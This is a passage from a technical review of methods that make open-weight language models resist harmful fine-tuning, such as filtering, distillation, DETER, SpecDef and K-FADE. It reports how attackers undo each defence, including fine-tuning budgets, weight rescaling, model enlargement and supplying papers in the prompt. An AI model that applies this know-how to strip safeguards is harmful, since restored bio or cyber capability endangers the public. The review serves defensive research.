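Shilov and colleagues measured this effect with a smaller model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. Spanish was the knowledge to remove, and they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. This percentage, which measures leakage, fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

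The next table compares this method with two filters on the biology task. The weak filter removed only articles classified as biology, and the strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The last two columns show how much less pretraining computation an unfiltered model would need to match each method's performance, so lower is better. Negative values mean the method did better than the unfiltered model.

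| Method | Biology tokens needed to recover | Penalty on general knowledge | Penalty on related sciences |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million | not reported | not reported |
| Weak filter | 85 million | −10% | 7% |
| Strict filter | 92 million | −15% | 67% |
| Removable weights | 92 million | 5% | 38% |

The removable weights gave no more resistance than the strict filter, but they did much less damage to the model's knowledge of related sciences. Restoring biology took 92 million tokens of biology text, about two thirds of the 137 million the model would have read without any removal (3.7% of a corpus of 3.7 billion). Each training step used 260,000 biology tokens, though, and someone adapting the model with fewer tokens per step might have needed fewer overall.

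### Training a fresh student

A developer who has already trained the model can train a new one, starting from random weights, to copy the old model's outputs. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs, on Korean text as well as English, until the two behaved almost identically. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the bilingual model relearned it much faster. A randomly initialised model that had copied the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

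Even perfect unlearning of a model's behaviour can leave the knowledge in its weights, while a new network that copies the behaviour doesn't acquire the knowledge. The practical method is to unlearn the subject with an ordinary technique, which may be shallow, and then train a new student model to imitate the result. In tests with 100-million-parameter models, the student resisted 500 steps of relearning far better than its teacher, and in some cases came close to a model trained on perfectly filtered data. Lee and colleagues tried several learning rates and reported the worst case for the defender.

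A fresh student costs about as much as another pretraining run. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues damage the unlearned model instead of discarding it:

student's starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

At α = 0 the student's weights are unchanged, and at α = β = 1 they are random. The developer then trains the damaged student to imitate the undamaged copy. Larger values of α gave more resistance, but the student took longer to repair. At its strongest setting, the method matched the resistance of perfect filtering using 60% to 80% of the computation, and it needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

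The student also inherits the teacher's faults. In an experiment on removing multiplication and division, the teacher trained with RMU had only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction, and its student resisted relearning less well than students of better teachers.

The evidence from a realistic model is weaker. Lee and colleagues applied the version that needs less compute to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, and tested the result on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions. The model relearned the removed knowledge more slowly than after unlearning alone, but its MMLU score fell by an average of 4.88%, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little repair, which used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. Koh and colleagues had the same difficulty with image classifiers, where a fresh student was well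 protected but performed poorly at its intended task.

### DETER: training against the removed documents

Filtering leaves the developer with rejected documents. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) uses some of them to train the model against medicine while it is still learning everything else. Like Rathi and Radford, Glarou and Jaggi used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject.

A classifier first ranks the training documents by how medical they are. The developer removes the highest-ranked ones until they account for 20% of all tokens, which catches 99% of medical documents but also takes out many others. The most medical quarter of the removed text becomes the suppression set. Pretraining then runs normally on the filtered data, but after every 50 steps the model takes one step of gradient ascent on the suppression set. Leaving out the optimiser's own adjustments, that step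 is

new weights = old weights + c × η × gradient of the loss on removed medical text

Here η is the current learning rate and c is usually 5, so the step backwards is larger than the steps forwards. It adds only about 2% to the computation.

Gradient ascent has a poor record as an unlearning method because it tends to wreck the model. In DETER, the 50 ordinary steps between ascent steps seem to repair most of the damage to other subjects. When Glarou and Jaggi applied gradient ascent to a finished 521-million-parameter model, using the same documents, undoing it took only about 5% more fine-tuning than undoing filtering alone. When the ascent was spread through pretraining, undoing it took more than 13 times as much. In tests on a small model, gradient ascent also worked better than six suppression losses that were more elaborate.

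Optimisers keep a running record of past gradients, and DETER keeps separate records for learning and suppression. This separation turned out to be important, because with a shared record the loss on biology papers rose by 25.6 instead of 0.57. The medical loss was also far higher at release with a shared record, but nearly all of the extra loss vanished in the first few steps of an attack.

Glarou and Jaggi measured resistance as Rathi and Radford had, by fine-tuning on PubMed until the model matched the unfiltered model's loss on other PubMed papers. They tuned the learning rate separately for each model to make the attack as fast as possible. The middle columns give the millions of tokens the attack took. RMU here was applied to a model that had already been through document filtering. The last column gives the increase in loss on biology exam questions, compared with the unfiltered model,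 after filtering alone and after DETER.

| Parameters | Filtering | RMU | Token filtering | DETER | DETER ÷ filtering | Biology loss, filtering / DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 | 3.1 | +0.49 / +1.01 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 4.1 | +0.30 / +0.73 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 | 13.5 | +0.40 / +0.70 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 | 20.4 | +0.44 / +0.59 |

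At the largest size, DETER took about 20 times as much fine-tuning to undo as filtering alone, compared with about 1.5 times for RMU and 2.2 times for token filtering. DETER increased loss by 0.59 on biology, the closest subject that the developer wanted to keep. This means that the model gives each token of a correct answer, on average, a little over half the probability that the unfiltered model does. Most of the increase comes from the filter, which raises loss by 0.44 without any suppression. Token filtering and RMU raised biology loss more at this size, by 1.01 and 1.13. On general text, DETER's loss was only 0.01 above the unfiltered model's.

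### What the twentyfold figure means

The 2.09 million tokens needed to undo DETER are about 0.01% of the roughly 20 billion used to pretrain the model. Each fine-tuning step used 40,960 tokens, so undoing DETER took about 51 steps and undoing the filter took between two and three. DETER is a large improvement, but filtering is a very weak baseline, and if undoing it had taken one more step, the ratio would have been about 15 instead of 20.

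A model can also match the unfiltered model's loss on PubMed without regaining its medical knowledge. The unfiltered model trained on educational web pages, so a little fine-tuning on PubMed may mostly teach a model how medical papers are written. At 521 million parameters, the filtered model caught up on PubMed after 0.12 million tokens, but its loss on medical exam questions was 1.37 above the unfiltered model's before fine-tuning and 1.54 above it afterwards. The DETER model's loss on the same questions fell from 5.33 above the unfiltered model's to 2.32 above it, which is still a large gap. The token counts in the table therefore probably understate how much fine-tuning it would take to make either model medically useful.

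DETER also compares less favourably with token filtering on exam questions than on PubMed text, where it took nine times as many tokens to undo. Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack on the largest model to about 16 million tokens. The DETER model stayed worse at medical questions than the filtered model throughout, but by the end it was no worse than the token-filtered model. Glarou and Jaggi suggest combining DETER with token filtering, but have not yet tried it.

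### Starting suppression late

Glarou and Jaggi also tested whether suppression has to run from the beginning. They kept the number of suppression steps the same and adjusted their strength so that general performance stayed about equal.

| Parameters | Suppression starts after | Fine-tuning needed, relative to filtering | Biology loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0% of pretraining | 3.1 | +1.01 |
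| 113 million | 20% | 3.0 | +0.90 |
| 113 million | 60% | 3.7 | +1.18 |
| 224 million | 0% | 4.1 | +0.73 |
| 224 million | 20% | 6.1 | +0.72 |
| 224 million | 60% | 6.8 | +0.96 |
| 521 million | 0% | 13.5 | +0.70 |
| 521 million | 60% | 16.0 | +1.02 |

Starting suppression 60% of the way through training gave the most resistance at every model size, but also did the most damage to biology knowledge. At 521 million parameters, an early start kept about 85% of the resistance with much less damage. Starting filtering late, by contrast, lets the model learn the unwanted material first. DETER filters from the beginning and delays only suppression.

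Glarou and Jaggi tentatively suggest that a model early in pretraining hasn't yet separated medicine from neighbouring subjects, so an attack on one affects features they all share. Larger models may separate them sooner. Glarou and Jaggi did not test late starts at 1.03 billion parameters.

### Would it work on a much larger model?

DETER's advantage over filtering rises with each increase in model size, from 3 times to 20. This trend is not a safe basis for extrapolating to gpt-oss-120b, which is more than a hundred times larger than the biggest model tested, because part of the rise comes from filtering getting relatively weaker. The training needed to undo the filter, as a share of pretraining tokens, fell about twelvefold between the smallest model and the largest. For DETER, that share was 0.017%, 0.010%, 0.015% and 0.010% at the four sizes, so its resistance did not grow by this measure.

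The number of tokens needed to undo DETER grew by a factor of about 5.4 as the model grew by a factor of 9. If that relationship held up to 100 billion parameters, undoing DETER would take about 70 million tokens, less than a quarter of what O'Brien and colleagues used in their attack. Four data points are far too few for such a forecast, especially as Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model only once. They also lowered the suppression strength from 5 to 3 and used a stricter token filter for the largest model, so its results are not fully comparable with the others.

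The trend might also reverse. Rathi and Radford found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size, but they warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from a few examples that slip past the filter or appear in its prompt. Whether larger models need more extensive filtering is an open question, according to Casper and colleagues. Shilov and colleagues' removable weights might work better because they leaked less as models grew, but the evidence only covers models of up to 64 million parameters.

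### What filtering can't keep out

A model can learn part of almost any subject from harmless text. After Glarou and Jaggi removed 99% of medical documents, their largest filtered model's loss on PubMed was only 0.21 above the unfiltered model's. Much of what a medical paper says can be predicted from biology, chemistry and ordinary English. A developer can remove the neighbouring subjects too, as Shilov and colleagues' strict filter did, but this greatly weakens the model in those subjects. O'Brien and colleagues also trained filtered models on documents full of false information about biological threats. This often raised the models' scores, perhaps because any biology-related text helped them guess.

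Filtering seems to work best for precise facts that appear in relatively few documents. O'Brien and colleagues report that it has not reliably made models more robust when the target is a general tendency, such as toxic language. Casper and colleagues add that filtering has also failed for some niche scientific topics, and that OpenAI's researchers found it ineffective in gpt-oss. Developers rarely publish how much they filtered, so outsiders can't tell why one attempt worked and another didn't. Tencent and Alibaba are relying on filtering to separate hacking from defending against hackers, but none of the filtering experiments described here tested whether it can.

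A user can also supply the missing knowledge while using the model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats based on the abstracts of scientific papers. The filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, and adding it to a filtered model gave the best protection overall, but no model withstood fine-tuning and a supplied abstract together. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can search for the right passage could often just read it. This is less reassuring if the model can do more with the passage than the user can, such as combining it with others into a working plan.

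Finally, before starting an expensive training run, the developer has to choose what to remove. Casper and colleagues note that a mistake in the filter may not show until the run ends, and correcting it may mean starting again. The developer also cannot filter out a danger nobody has thought of yet. Distillation partly avoids this problem because it begins with a finished model, though it still costs more than half as much as retraining.

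With removable weights, a developer could postpone the decision by getting two models from one training run: a full version for vetted users and a reduced one for release. In the standard setup, the full version was poor at biology, and an ordinary model could have matched it with 85% less computation. Shilov and colleagues reduced that figure to 30% by letting biology text change more of the network. With that change, however, the reduced version retained somewhat more biology knowledge than a model trained on filtered data.

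## Can resistance be guaranteed mathematically?

Nobody has yet proved that a released language model must take a long time to retrain. Researchers have tried to base a proof on either the shape of the loss, which limits how large a training step can be, or the amount of information the weights hold about the restricted subject. Domenic Rosati of Dalhousie University is the first author of the main paper on each approach, and both papers prove that the approach can't give the guarantee a developer would want.

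Experiments can't provide the guarantee either, because they only give an upper limit on how much training recovery takes, and a guarantee needs a lower limit. Glarou and Jaggi needed 2.09 million tokens to undo DETER, the fewest across the learning rates and schedules they tried, but a better method might need fewer.

### What a certificate would have to prove

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues define recovery time for one fully specified adapter. The specification covers which weights the adapter trains, the optimiser, the rule for step sizes and the way of choosing examples. Then

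recovery time = the first step at which the expected loss on the restricted data is ε or less

Here ε is the loss at which the developer would consider the capability restored. The loss is an expected value because training involves random choices. If the adapter never brings the loss down to ε, the recovery time is infinite.

A certificate is a number B, calculated from some property of the released weights, with a proof that

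B ≤ the shortest recovery time of any adapter in a stated family

Suppose a developer could prove that no adapter in the family can lower the loss by more than 0.001 in any one step. If the loss has to fall by 0.5, recovery would take at least 500 steps. Li and colleagues proved a limit of this form for gradient sealing, but only for the first step.

A certificate is of little use if it covers only a narrow family of training methods. For example, one that covers a single optimiser at a single learning rate guarantees nothing against an adapter who changes either. The definition also counts only training steps, so a developer has to account separately for any changes the adapter makes to the weights before training, and for anything that increases the compute per step.

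*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes strong resistance, where the model never becomes harmful however long the adapter trains it, from weak resistance, where becoming harmful takes at least a certain number of training steps. With ordinary published weights, an adapter can always retrain the model from scratch, which rules out strong resistance against an unlimited budget and limits how much weak resistance a developer could prove.

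### Sharp curvature and small steps

The first approach uses the curvature of the loss. Suppose a model has two weights, u and v, and the adapter's loss is

loss = ½ × (1,000u² + v²)

The best value for both weights, u and v, is 0. A training step multiplies u by (1 − 1,000η) and v by (1 − η), where η is the learning rate. If η is above 0.002, u grows in magnitude at every step and training fails. The adapter therefore has to use a learning rate so small that v barely moves at each step. At η = 0.001, halving v takes 693 steps. If each step multiplied u by (1 − η) as well, the adapter could set η to 1 and bring both weights to zero in a single step.

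The ratio between the sharpest and the gentlest curvature, here 1,000, is called the condition number, κ. For a bowl-shaped loss and a learning rate of one divided by the sharpest curvature, a standard result is

squared distance from the best weights after t steps ≤ (1 − 1/κ)^t × squared distance at the start

*Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) defines an immunised model using the condition number, κ. For the harmful task, κ must be much larger when training a new last layer on the model's features than when training directly on the raw inputs. For the intended task, κ must be no larger than with the raw inputs, and performance must stay about the same.

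Under this definition, a linear model cannot be immunised if the harmful and harmless data vary most along the same directions, in the same order of importance. In that case, no set of features can raise κ for one and lower it for the other. Similar domains were also the hardest to separate in the experiments with pruning and EncoderLock.

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) points out that a large κ does not guarantee slow training. The formula gives only an upper limit on the remaining distance. When κ is large, this limit falls slowly, but the actual distance may fall much faster. In the example above, with κ = 1,000 and η = 0.001, an adapter who starts at u = 1 and v = 0 finishes in one step, while one who starts at u = 0 and v = 1 needs 693 steps to get halfway.

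### SpecDef

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues found a way to raise curvature in large networks without measuring it directly. A weight matrix turns one list of numbers into another, and its largest singular value is the most it can stretch a list. They prove that the sharpest curvature of the loss is at least the product of this stretch, the stretches of the calculations on either side, and two numbers between 0 and 1 that measure how well their directions line up. Increasing the matrix's largest singular value therefore raises the lower limit on curvature, although the limit is of little use if the directions line up badly.

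SpecDef (short for spectral deformation) multiplies the largest singular values of a few matrices by a number α. It then adds layers that shrink the results by the same factor, so the model's outputs stay the same apart from rounding. This function-preserving reparameterisation changes the weights and the course of later training. Applying SpecDef needs no training, and processing ten layers of a 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss model took under 15 seconds.

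A model with two weights, a and b, shows what such a change can do. Its output is a × b, the adapter is training it to output 2, the loss is half the squared error, and the learning rate is 0.01.

| a | b | Output at release | Output after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 | about 10,000 |

All three versions give the same output at release. Moderate rescaling lets the adapter reach the goal in one step, but extreme rescaling makes the same step overshoot by far. This is because the curvature for b is a², which is a million in the last row.

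The adapter could still train the last version by cutting the learning rate to one millionth. That works here because b alone can fix the output. In a real network, much of the learning has to happen in other weights, which would hardly change at that rate. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues note that many language models stop learning below a rate of about one millionth, because the updates are too small to have a numerical effect. SpecDef is designed to push the highest stable rate below this floor. The floor is an experimental observation about today's models and training software.

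The researchers tested SpecDef on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model that had already undergone unlearning, applying it to 25 singular values in each of five layers. Without SpecDef, fine-tuning raised the model's score on WMDP's biology questions above 60% at every learning rate they tried. With α at 10,000, every run broke the model, within about 13 steps on average, and its score stayed near 20%. Scores on general exams changed by no more than about one point at release, even with α at a billion. Three optimisers designed to cope with curvature also failed to get around the protection, though α had to reach 100,000 before every run with one of them, Muon, failed.

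Smaller values of α could make harmful fine-tuning faster, as the second row of the table shows. When the researchers fine-tuned a Llama model to answer harmful requests at the lowest learning rate, a run took 293 steps on average without SpecDef and 33 with α at 1,000, though at least one of the three runs also damaged the model. With α at 10,000, the model still gave harmful answers to 61.7% of requests on average after fine-tuning at that rate. α had to reach a million before every run broke the model.

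SpecDef mostly works by wrecking a model during fine-tuning, so the tests are better evidence that it destroys models than that it slows their learning. It also wrecks a model during harmless fine-tuning, as Rosati, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge. This might suit the leaf company, but not the developer of a general language model.

### What an informed adapter can do

The same paper proves that an adapter who understands the method can undo its effect by making the model larger. If one matrix stretches its input by a factor of a million, two matrices in a row can do the same by stretching it by a factor of a thousand each, and three by a factor of a hundred each. In general, if M is the largest singular value in a network of n layers, the adapter can reduce it to M^(1/k) by adding at most (k − 1) × n layers.

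The developer's defence is much less efficient than the adapter's response. Squaring M only doubles the k the adapter needs to get back to the same level, so the required k grows with the logarithm of M.

The researchers confirmed this on a 360-million-parameter model after applying SpecDef to all its layers.

| Inflation (α) | Growth in model size needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 4 times |
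| 1 million | about 6 times |
| 10 million | about 10 times |

At the highest setting, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. The model is so small that these increases are trivial. If the same ratio held for gpt-oss-120b, the enlarged model would have more than a trillion weights, and most individuals would be unable to train it, though a government still could.

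The theorem gives an enlargement that is sufficient to undo the protection, but it doesn't guarantee that an attacker needs it, because a method that takes fewer resources may exist. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues think general methods of that kind are unlikely, but they concede that SpecDef in particular isn't secure, because it doesn't hide its changes from someone who knows what to look for.

One paper concludes that slowing convergence can't provide security against adversaries. Part of its argument is a proof that, under standard assumptions about the network and its inputs, a developer can raise curvature without limit only through the weight matrices, and that someone adapting the model can then reverse the change. The rest is a claim that other ways of slowing training are worse. A developer could try to leave the model where training gets stuck, but such spots are rare in large networks,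 hard to find and possible to escape with noisy training. Moving the weights far from those that suit the harmful task has also worked badly in practice. These arguments from earlier research are reasonable, but they don't prove that every other method would fail.

The result matters less when the harm is accidental. A business that fine-tunes a chatbot on its own customer records may unintentionally weaken the model's refusals, without trying to get around a defence. A model that stops working when fine-tuned would prevent this, but the business wants a chatbot it can train. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* warns that people with harmless aims would then have a strong reason to remove the defence.

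### Adding a plateau

Nguyen and colleagues try to fill the gap in the curvature argument by also making the harmful loss flat around the released weights, so that each harmful training step lowers it only slightly. Their method, BECON, penalises the amount by which one small step of this kind would lower the loss, and widens the range of curvatures.

They prove a lower limit on the loss that remains after training, which is the right kind of result for a certificate. In outline, it is

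remaining excess loss ≥ a shrinking share of the initial excess loss − a term that grows with the squared gradients along the way

The excess loss is how far the loss is above its lowest possible value. The last term is the problem, because it depends on the gradients at every point the adapter passes through, and the developer has flattened the loss only around the starting point. The proof also assumes a bowl-shaped loss and training steps that use all the data at once, and neither assumption holds when fine-tuning a language model.

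The experiments support the view that curvature alone isn't enough. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Llama model on arithmetic problems with harmful examples mixed in. Afterwards, 23.9% of its answers to malicious requests were harmful. Raising κ beforehand reduced this to 20.1%, flattening the loss reduced it to 10.4%, and doing both reduced it to 3.7%.

But BECON's protection broke down against an adapter who trained only on harmful data. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.0% after five passes through the data to 27.5% after 20 passes and 52.5% after 100. With a learning rate five times higher, it reached 34.3% after five passes. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues had predicted this weakness, because an adapter can safely take larger steps where the loss is flat. Nguyen and colleagues describe BECON as slowing harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it, and claim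 no universal guarantee.

### Why missing information gives no guarantee

The second approach seems more promising because it aims to remove the knowledge itself. It uses mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about one thing from another. If a developer draws up a set of harmful documents and trains the model on independently chosen data that includes none of them, the mutual information between the weights and those documents is exactly zero.

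This result is narrow because the measure covers only a particular set of documents, and a model can learn much of the same subject from harmless ones. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues prove the stronger claim that mutual information alone, even when it is zero, can't give a useful lower limit on recovery time.

Their argument begins with function-preserving reparameterisation, which changes a model's weights without changing its outputs. The three versions of the two-weight model in the table above contain the same information, since anyone who knows the rescaling can convert one into another. A certificate based only on information would have to give all three the same B, so B could be no larger than the shortest recovery time among them. In one run with BERT-Tiny, the language model from their earlier scrubbing test, rescaling of this kind cut recovery from 280 steps to 25.

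Training order can also change recovery time. For example, suppose a model has a single weight, θ, which is also its output. The weight starts at zero, and the model trains on ten examples with learning rate 0.1 and loss ½(θ − y)², where y is the correct answer. Nine examples are safe and have the answer 0. The other is harmful, and its answer is +1 or −1 with equal probability.

If the harmful example comes last, the weight ends at +0.1 or −0.1. If it comes first, the weight moves to the same value, and then each of the nine safe examples shrinks it by a tenth:

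0.1 × 0.9⁹ = 0.0387

In both cases the sign of the weight reveals the harmful answer with certainty, so the weights hold exactly one bit of information about it.

Now an adapter trains on the harmful example with learning rate 0.01 and counts the model as recovered once its loss is 0.4 or less. Each step multiplies the loss by 0.99², or 0.9801.

| When the model saw the harmful example | Information held | Loss at release | Steps to recover |
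|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 bit | 0.462 | 8 |
| Last | 1 bit | 0.405 | 1 |
| Never | 0 bits | 0.500 | 12 |

Recovery can therefore take either eight steps or one for the same information. In this example, the difference comes entirely from the loss at release, which an ordinary test would reveal. The example also depends on exact arithmetic, because rounding could erase a very small weight and the information in its sign.

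The pattern was weaker in language models. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter Pythia model on a target task at different points in a stream of other text. Recovery tended to be quicker when the target task came later, but for sorting news stories, recovery time fell mostly near the end of the stream, and for writing short descriptions, it fell only slightly. They didn't measure the information in these models.

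A model with no information about a task can still learn it quickly, despite what the last row of the table might suggest. The one-weight model from the start of this report, with output a × x and a = 0, learns its task in one step. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues extend it by adding separate weights for a useful task, and the developer trains these on safe data alone. The extended model has had no training on the harmful data, its outputs reveal nothing about the harmful task, and it performs the useful task. One training step still gives it the full harmful ability and leaves the useful weights unchanged. A certificate that covers this model and relies only on the absence of information about the harmful task therefore cannot guarantee that learning the task takes more than one step.

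A real filtered model would not necessarily recover so fast, because the input in this example is already the answer and the model only has to pass it on. But real networks can recover almost as fast. The researchers took the features of a pretrained Pythia model and attached a final section that gave the same output for every input, so that it revealed nothing about the category of a news story. The median run passed 70% accuracy after one step with one scaling of the weights and after 306 steps with another, although both gave identical outputs at release. The slower scaling was exactly equivalent to a learning rate 2,500 times smaller, so anyone free to choose the learning rate could adapt the model just as quickly.

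### Rescaling the Deep Ignorance models

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues then tested the argument on two of the 6.9-billion-parameter models from the Deep Ignorance experiments, one trained on unfiltered data and one on strictly filtered data. They fine-tuned each on 1,172 of WMDP's biology questions, four at a time, for 293 steps, and held back 100 questions for testing. They repeated this after rescaling the unfiltered model to slow its learning and the filtered one to speed it up. Neither rescaling changed the model's outputs before fine-tuning.

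| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-back questions | Median step at which training accuracy first reached 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, slowed | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, sped up | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

As released, the unfiltered model scored 14.7 points higher than the filtered model on the held-back questions. Speeding up the filtered model cut that gap to 6 points and eliminated the gap on the training questions. Slowing the unfiltered model put it slightly below the ordinary filtered model, even though it had trained on all the material that the filter removed.

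Rosati, Carbo and colleagues conclude that the resistance reported by O'Brien and colleagues is just an artefact of how the weights are scaled, and that filtering may provide little or no resistance to tampering, but the experiment doesn't support such a strong conclusion.

The main problem is that the researchers sped up the filtered model but never tried to speed up the unfiltered one, which might then have been faster again. By their own reasoning, the comparison should be between the fastest versions of each model that an adapter can reach. The slowed version shows that a developer could make an unfiltered model look resistant, but an adapter would have no reason to use that version.

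The 6-point gap on the held-back questions also remains. With 100 questions and three runs that differed only in the order of the training examples, it could be a real advantage or mostly noise. The speed comparison is even rougher, because the researchers checked accuracy every 25 steps and the released models' times of 125 and 150 steps are only one check apart. The models showed little resistance in this test, so rescaling had little to remove.

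The test was also much shorter than the one it challenges, training the adapter on exam questions for 293 steps, whereas O'Brien and colleagues trained on scientific papers for 10,000. It used plain gradient descent at one learning rate. The proof about rescaling applies only to plain gradient descent, and rescaling may affect more elaborate optimisers differently because they adjust the size of each weight's updates. The learning rate can matter a great deal. In Rosati, Zeng and colleagues' tests with another optimiser, the strictly filtered model reached only 47.6% in 510 steps at one rate, but passed 60% in about 126 steps at a rate three times higher.

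The experiment does show that part of the difference in recovery between two models can come from the scaling of their weights, so the difference alone doesn't measure how much the missing knowledge matters. The same doubt applies to DETER. Glarou and Jaggi didn't report trying rescaled weights, so nobody knows how much of the twentyfold advantage would remain after rescaling. O'Brien and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply by early December 2026. A fair test would rescale both models so that they learn as fast as possible, try several optimisers and learning rates on each, and train for thousands of steps.

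### Guarantees from outside the weights

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues don't rule out certificates altogether. They show that a certificate would have to limit how much progress an adapter can make over the whole of training, accounting for how the gradients change as the model learns. Nobody has established such a limit for a realistic language model.

Other proposals rely on something besides the published weights, such as a chip that runs the model only under approved conditions, or encryption that lets a computer use the weights without revealing them. Tse and colleagues consider cryptographic and hardware methods promising in concept but note that nobody has demonstrated them on the most capable models. Casper and colleagues doubt that such methods could have more than niche uses. They also note that a model locked to special hardware isn't open-weight in the usual sense, because people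 can't run all of it independently.

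## What do legitimate users lose, and can authorised adaptation be kept?

A model protected with SpecDef breaks during harmless fine-tuning, which a business adapting it as a chatbot would notice at once. Other losses are harder to spot. A protected model may do its intended job slightly worse, lose harmless knowledge close to the restricted domain, or learn new tasks poorly even when the developer has no objection to them. Users bear these losses, and the developer also pays for extra computation.

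### What papers measure

Researchers measure the loss on the intended task by running the same test before and after protection, and almost every paper reports the result. After Deng and colleagues applied SOPHON to five image classifiers, accuracy on the intended pictures was 96.2% for the largest, with 54 million weights, and 91.2% for the smallest, with 10 million. They suggest that a larger network has more capacity to both perform the intended task and resist unauthorised adaptation. That is plausible, though the smaller networks may also have been less accurate before protection.

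Damage to neighbouring knowledge needs its own tests, because a broad exam can hide it. If each of MMLU's 57 subjects counted equally, a model that lost 40 points in two of them would lose only 1.4 points overall. A drop of 1.0 point, as reported for RMU, could therefore come from slight damage everywhere or serious damage in one or two subjects.

Papers most often leave out the effect on harmless fine-tuning. A developer could measure it by training both versions of the model on the same n examples of a permitted task, with the same limit on attempts:

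adaptation loss(n) = best score from the unprotected weights − best score from the protected weights

In their main experiments, Deng and colleagues fine-tuned the protected classifier only on tasks they wanted to block. Those results therefore don't show whether a user could still train the classifier to recognise, say, types of cloud.

Papers report the developer's computation in units that are hard to compare. SOPHON and TAR give the number of processors, the disposable transfer learning paper gives the number of passes over the data, and DETER gives a percentage of pretraining compute.

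### Why neighbouring subjects suffer most

The approximation behind gradient collision also explains the damage to nearby subjects. When two texts have similar gradients, a training step that raises the loss on one also raises it on the other. A model uses many of the same features for papers on virology and cell biology, so their gradients are probably similar. Training the model to forget virology therefore also damages its knowledge of cell biology, but hardly changes its knowledge of cookery.

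More precise removal can't solve the whole problem in dual-use fields, where the same knowledge serves harmful and harmless purposes. A nursing student and a vaccine developer both need to know how a virus enters a cell, and so might someone with bad intentions. The developer can choose what to remove, but the weights don't hold a separate copy of each fact for each user, so anything removed is lost to everyone. Shilov and colleagues' strict filter, for example, greatly weakened their model in the sciences related to biology.

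### K-FADE and precise removal

McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, tried to keep this damage as small as possible. Their method, K-FADE, makes forbidden text less probable, but it first estimates which changes to the weights would disturb harmless text. Apart from a scaling factor, each step is

change in weights = (G + damping)⁻¹ × g

Here g is the gradient that suppresses the forget set, and G measures how much each change in the weights affects the model's outputs on the retain set. The damping is a small number that keeps the calculation stable.

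Suppose two weights are equally useful for suppression, so g = (1, 1), but harmless outputs are 100 times as sensitive to the first:

disturbance = ½ × (100 × first change² + second change²)

Moving both weights by 1 gives a suppression of 2 and a disturbance of 50.5. K-FADE moves the second weight 100 times as far as the first. Moving them by 0.02 and 1.98 gives the same suppression, with a disturbance of about 2.

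For a real model, G is as large as the Hessian and just as unmanageable, so K-FADE approximates it with much smaller matrices for each layer. In tests on models of up to 14 billion parameters, McKinney and colleagues found that the time this takes grows roughly in proportion to model size.

They used a single Nvidia H100 processor to apply eight K-FADE steps to Zephyr-7B, changing parts of four layers. To look for side effects, they compared the original and altered models on responses to 30,000 everyday instructions. The last column gives the average Kullback–Leibler divergence per token, which is zero if the model's predictions haven't changed.

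| Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | Conversation (out of 10) | Change on everyday instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.3% | 44.7% | 58.4% | 7.2 | 0 |
| ELM | 29.8% | 27.3% | 56.7% | 6.86 | 0.067 |
| RMU | 30.4% | 27.1% | 57.5% | 6.71 | 0.053 |
| K-FADE | 30.1% | 27.7% | 57.2% | 6.91 | 0.029 |

All three methods suppressed the hazardous subjects about equally. K-FADE changed everyday responses a little over half as much as RMU did, a difference that MMLU scores would not have shown.

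McKinney and colleagues also looked at the responses that changed most. The K-FADE model produced gibberish when asked how a virus enters a host cell or asked to compare two short DNA sequences. RMU failed on requests to summarise passages about smallpox, Ebola and the coronavirus. ELM had trouble with simple computer programs. These are the worst cases out of 30,000, but they are ordinary requests of the kind a biology teacher would soon make.

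The choice of retain set may be part of the cause. McKinney and colleagues used both harmless computing texts and encyclopedia articles for cybersecurity but only encyclopedia articles for biology, so G contained little information about which weights ordinary biology depends on. Adding biology texts might have helped, but Li, Pan and colleagues had found that, with RMU, retain texts close to the forbidden subject led the model to relearn it.

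### Do precision and resistance pull against each other?

K-FADE offers almost no resistance to fine-tuning, and McKinney and colleagues say it is not an effective defence for open-weight models. Nearly all of the biology performance returned after 200 training steps of eight examples each. For RMU and ELM, even training on encyclopedia articles was enough to restore it. K-FADE held up better against those articles, but not against harmless biology papers.

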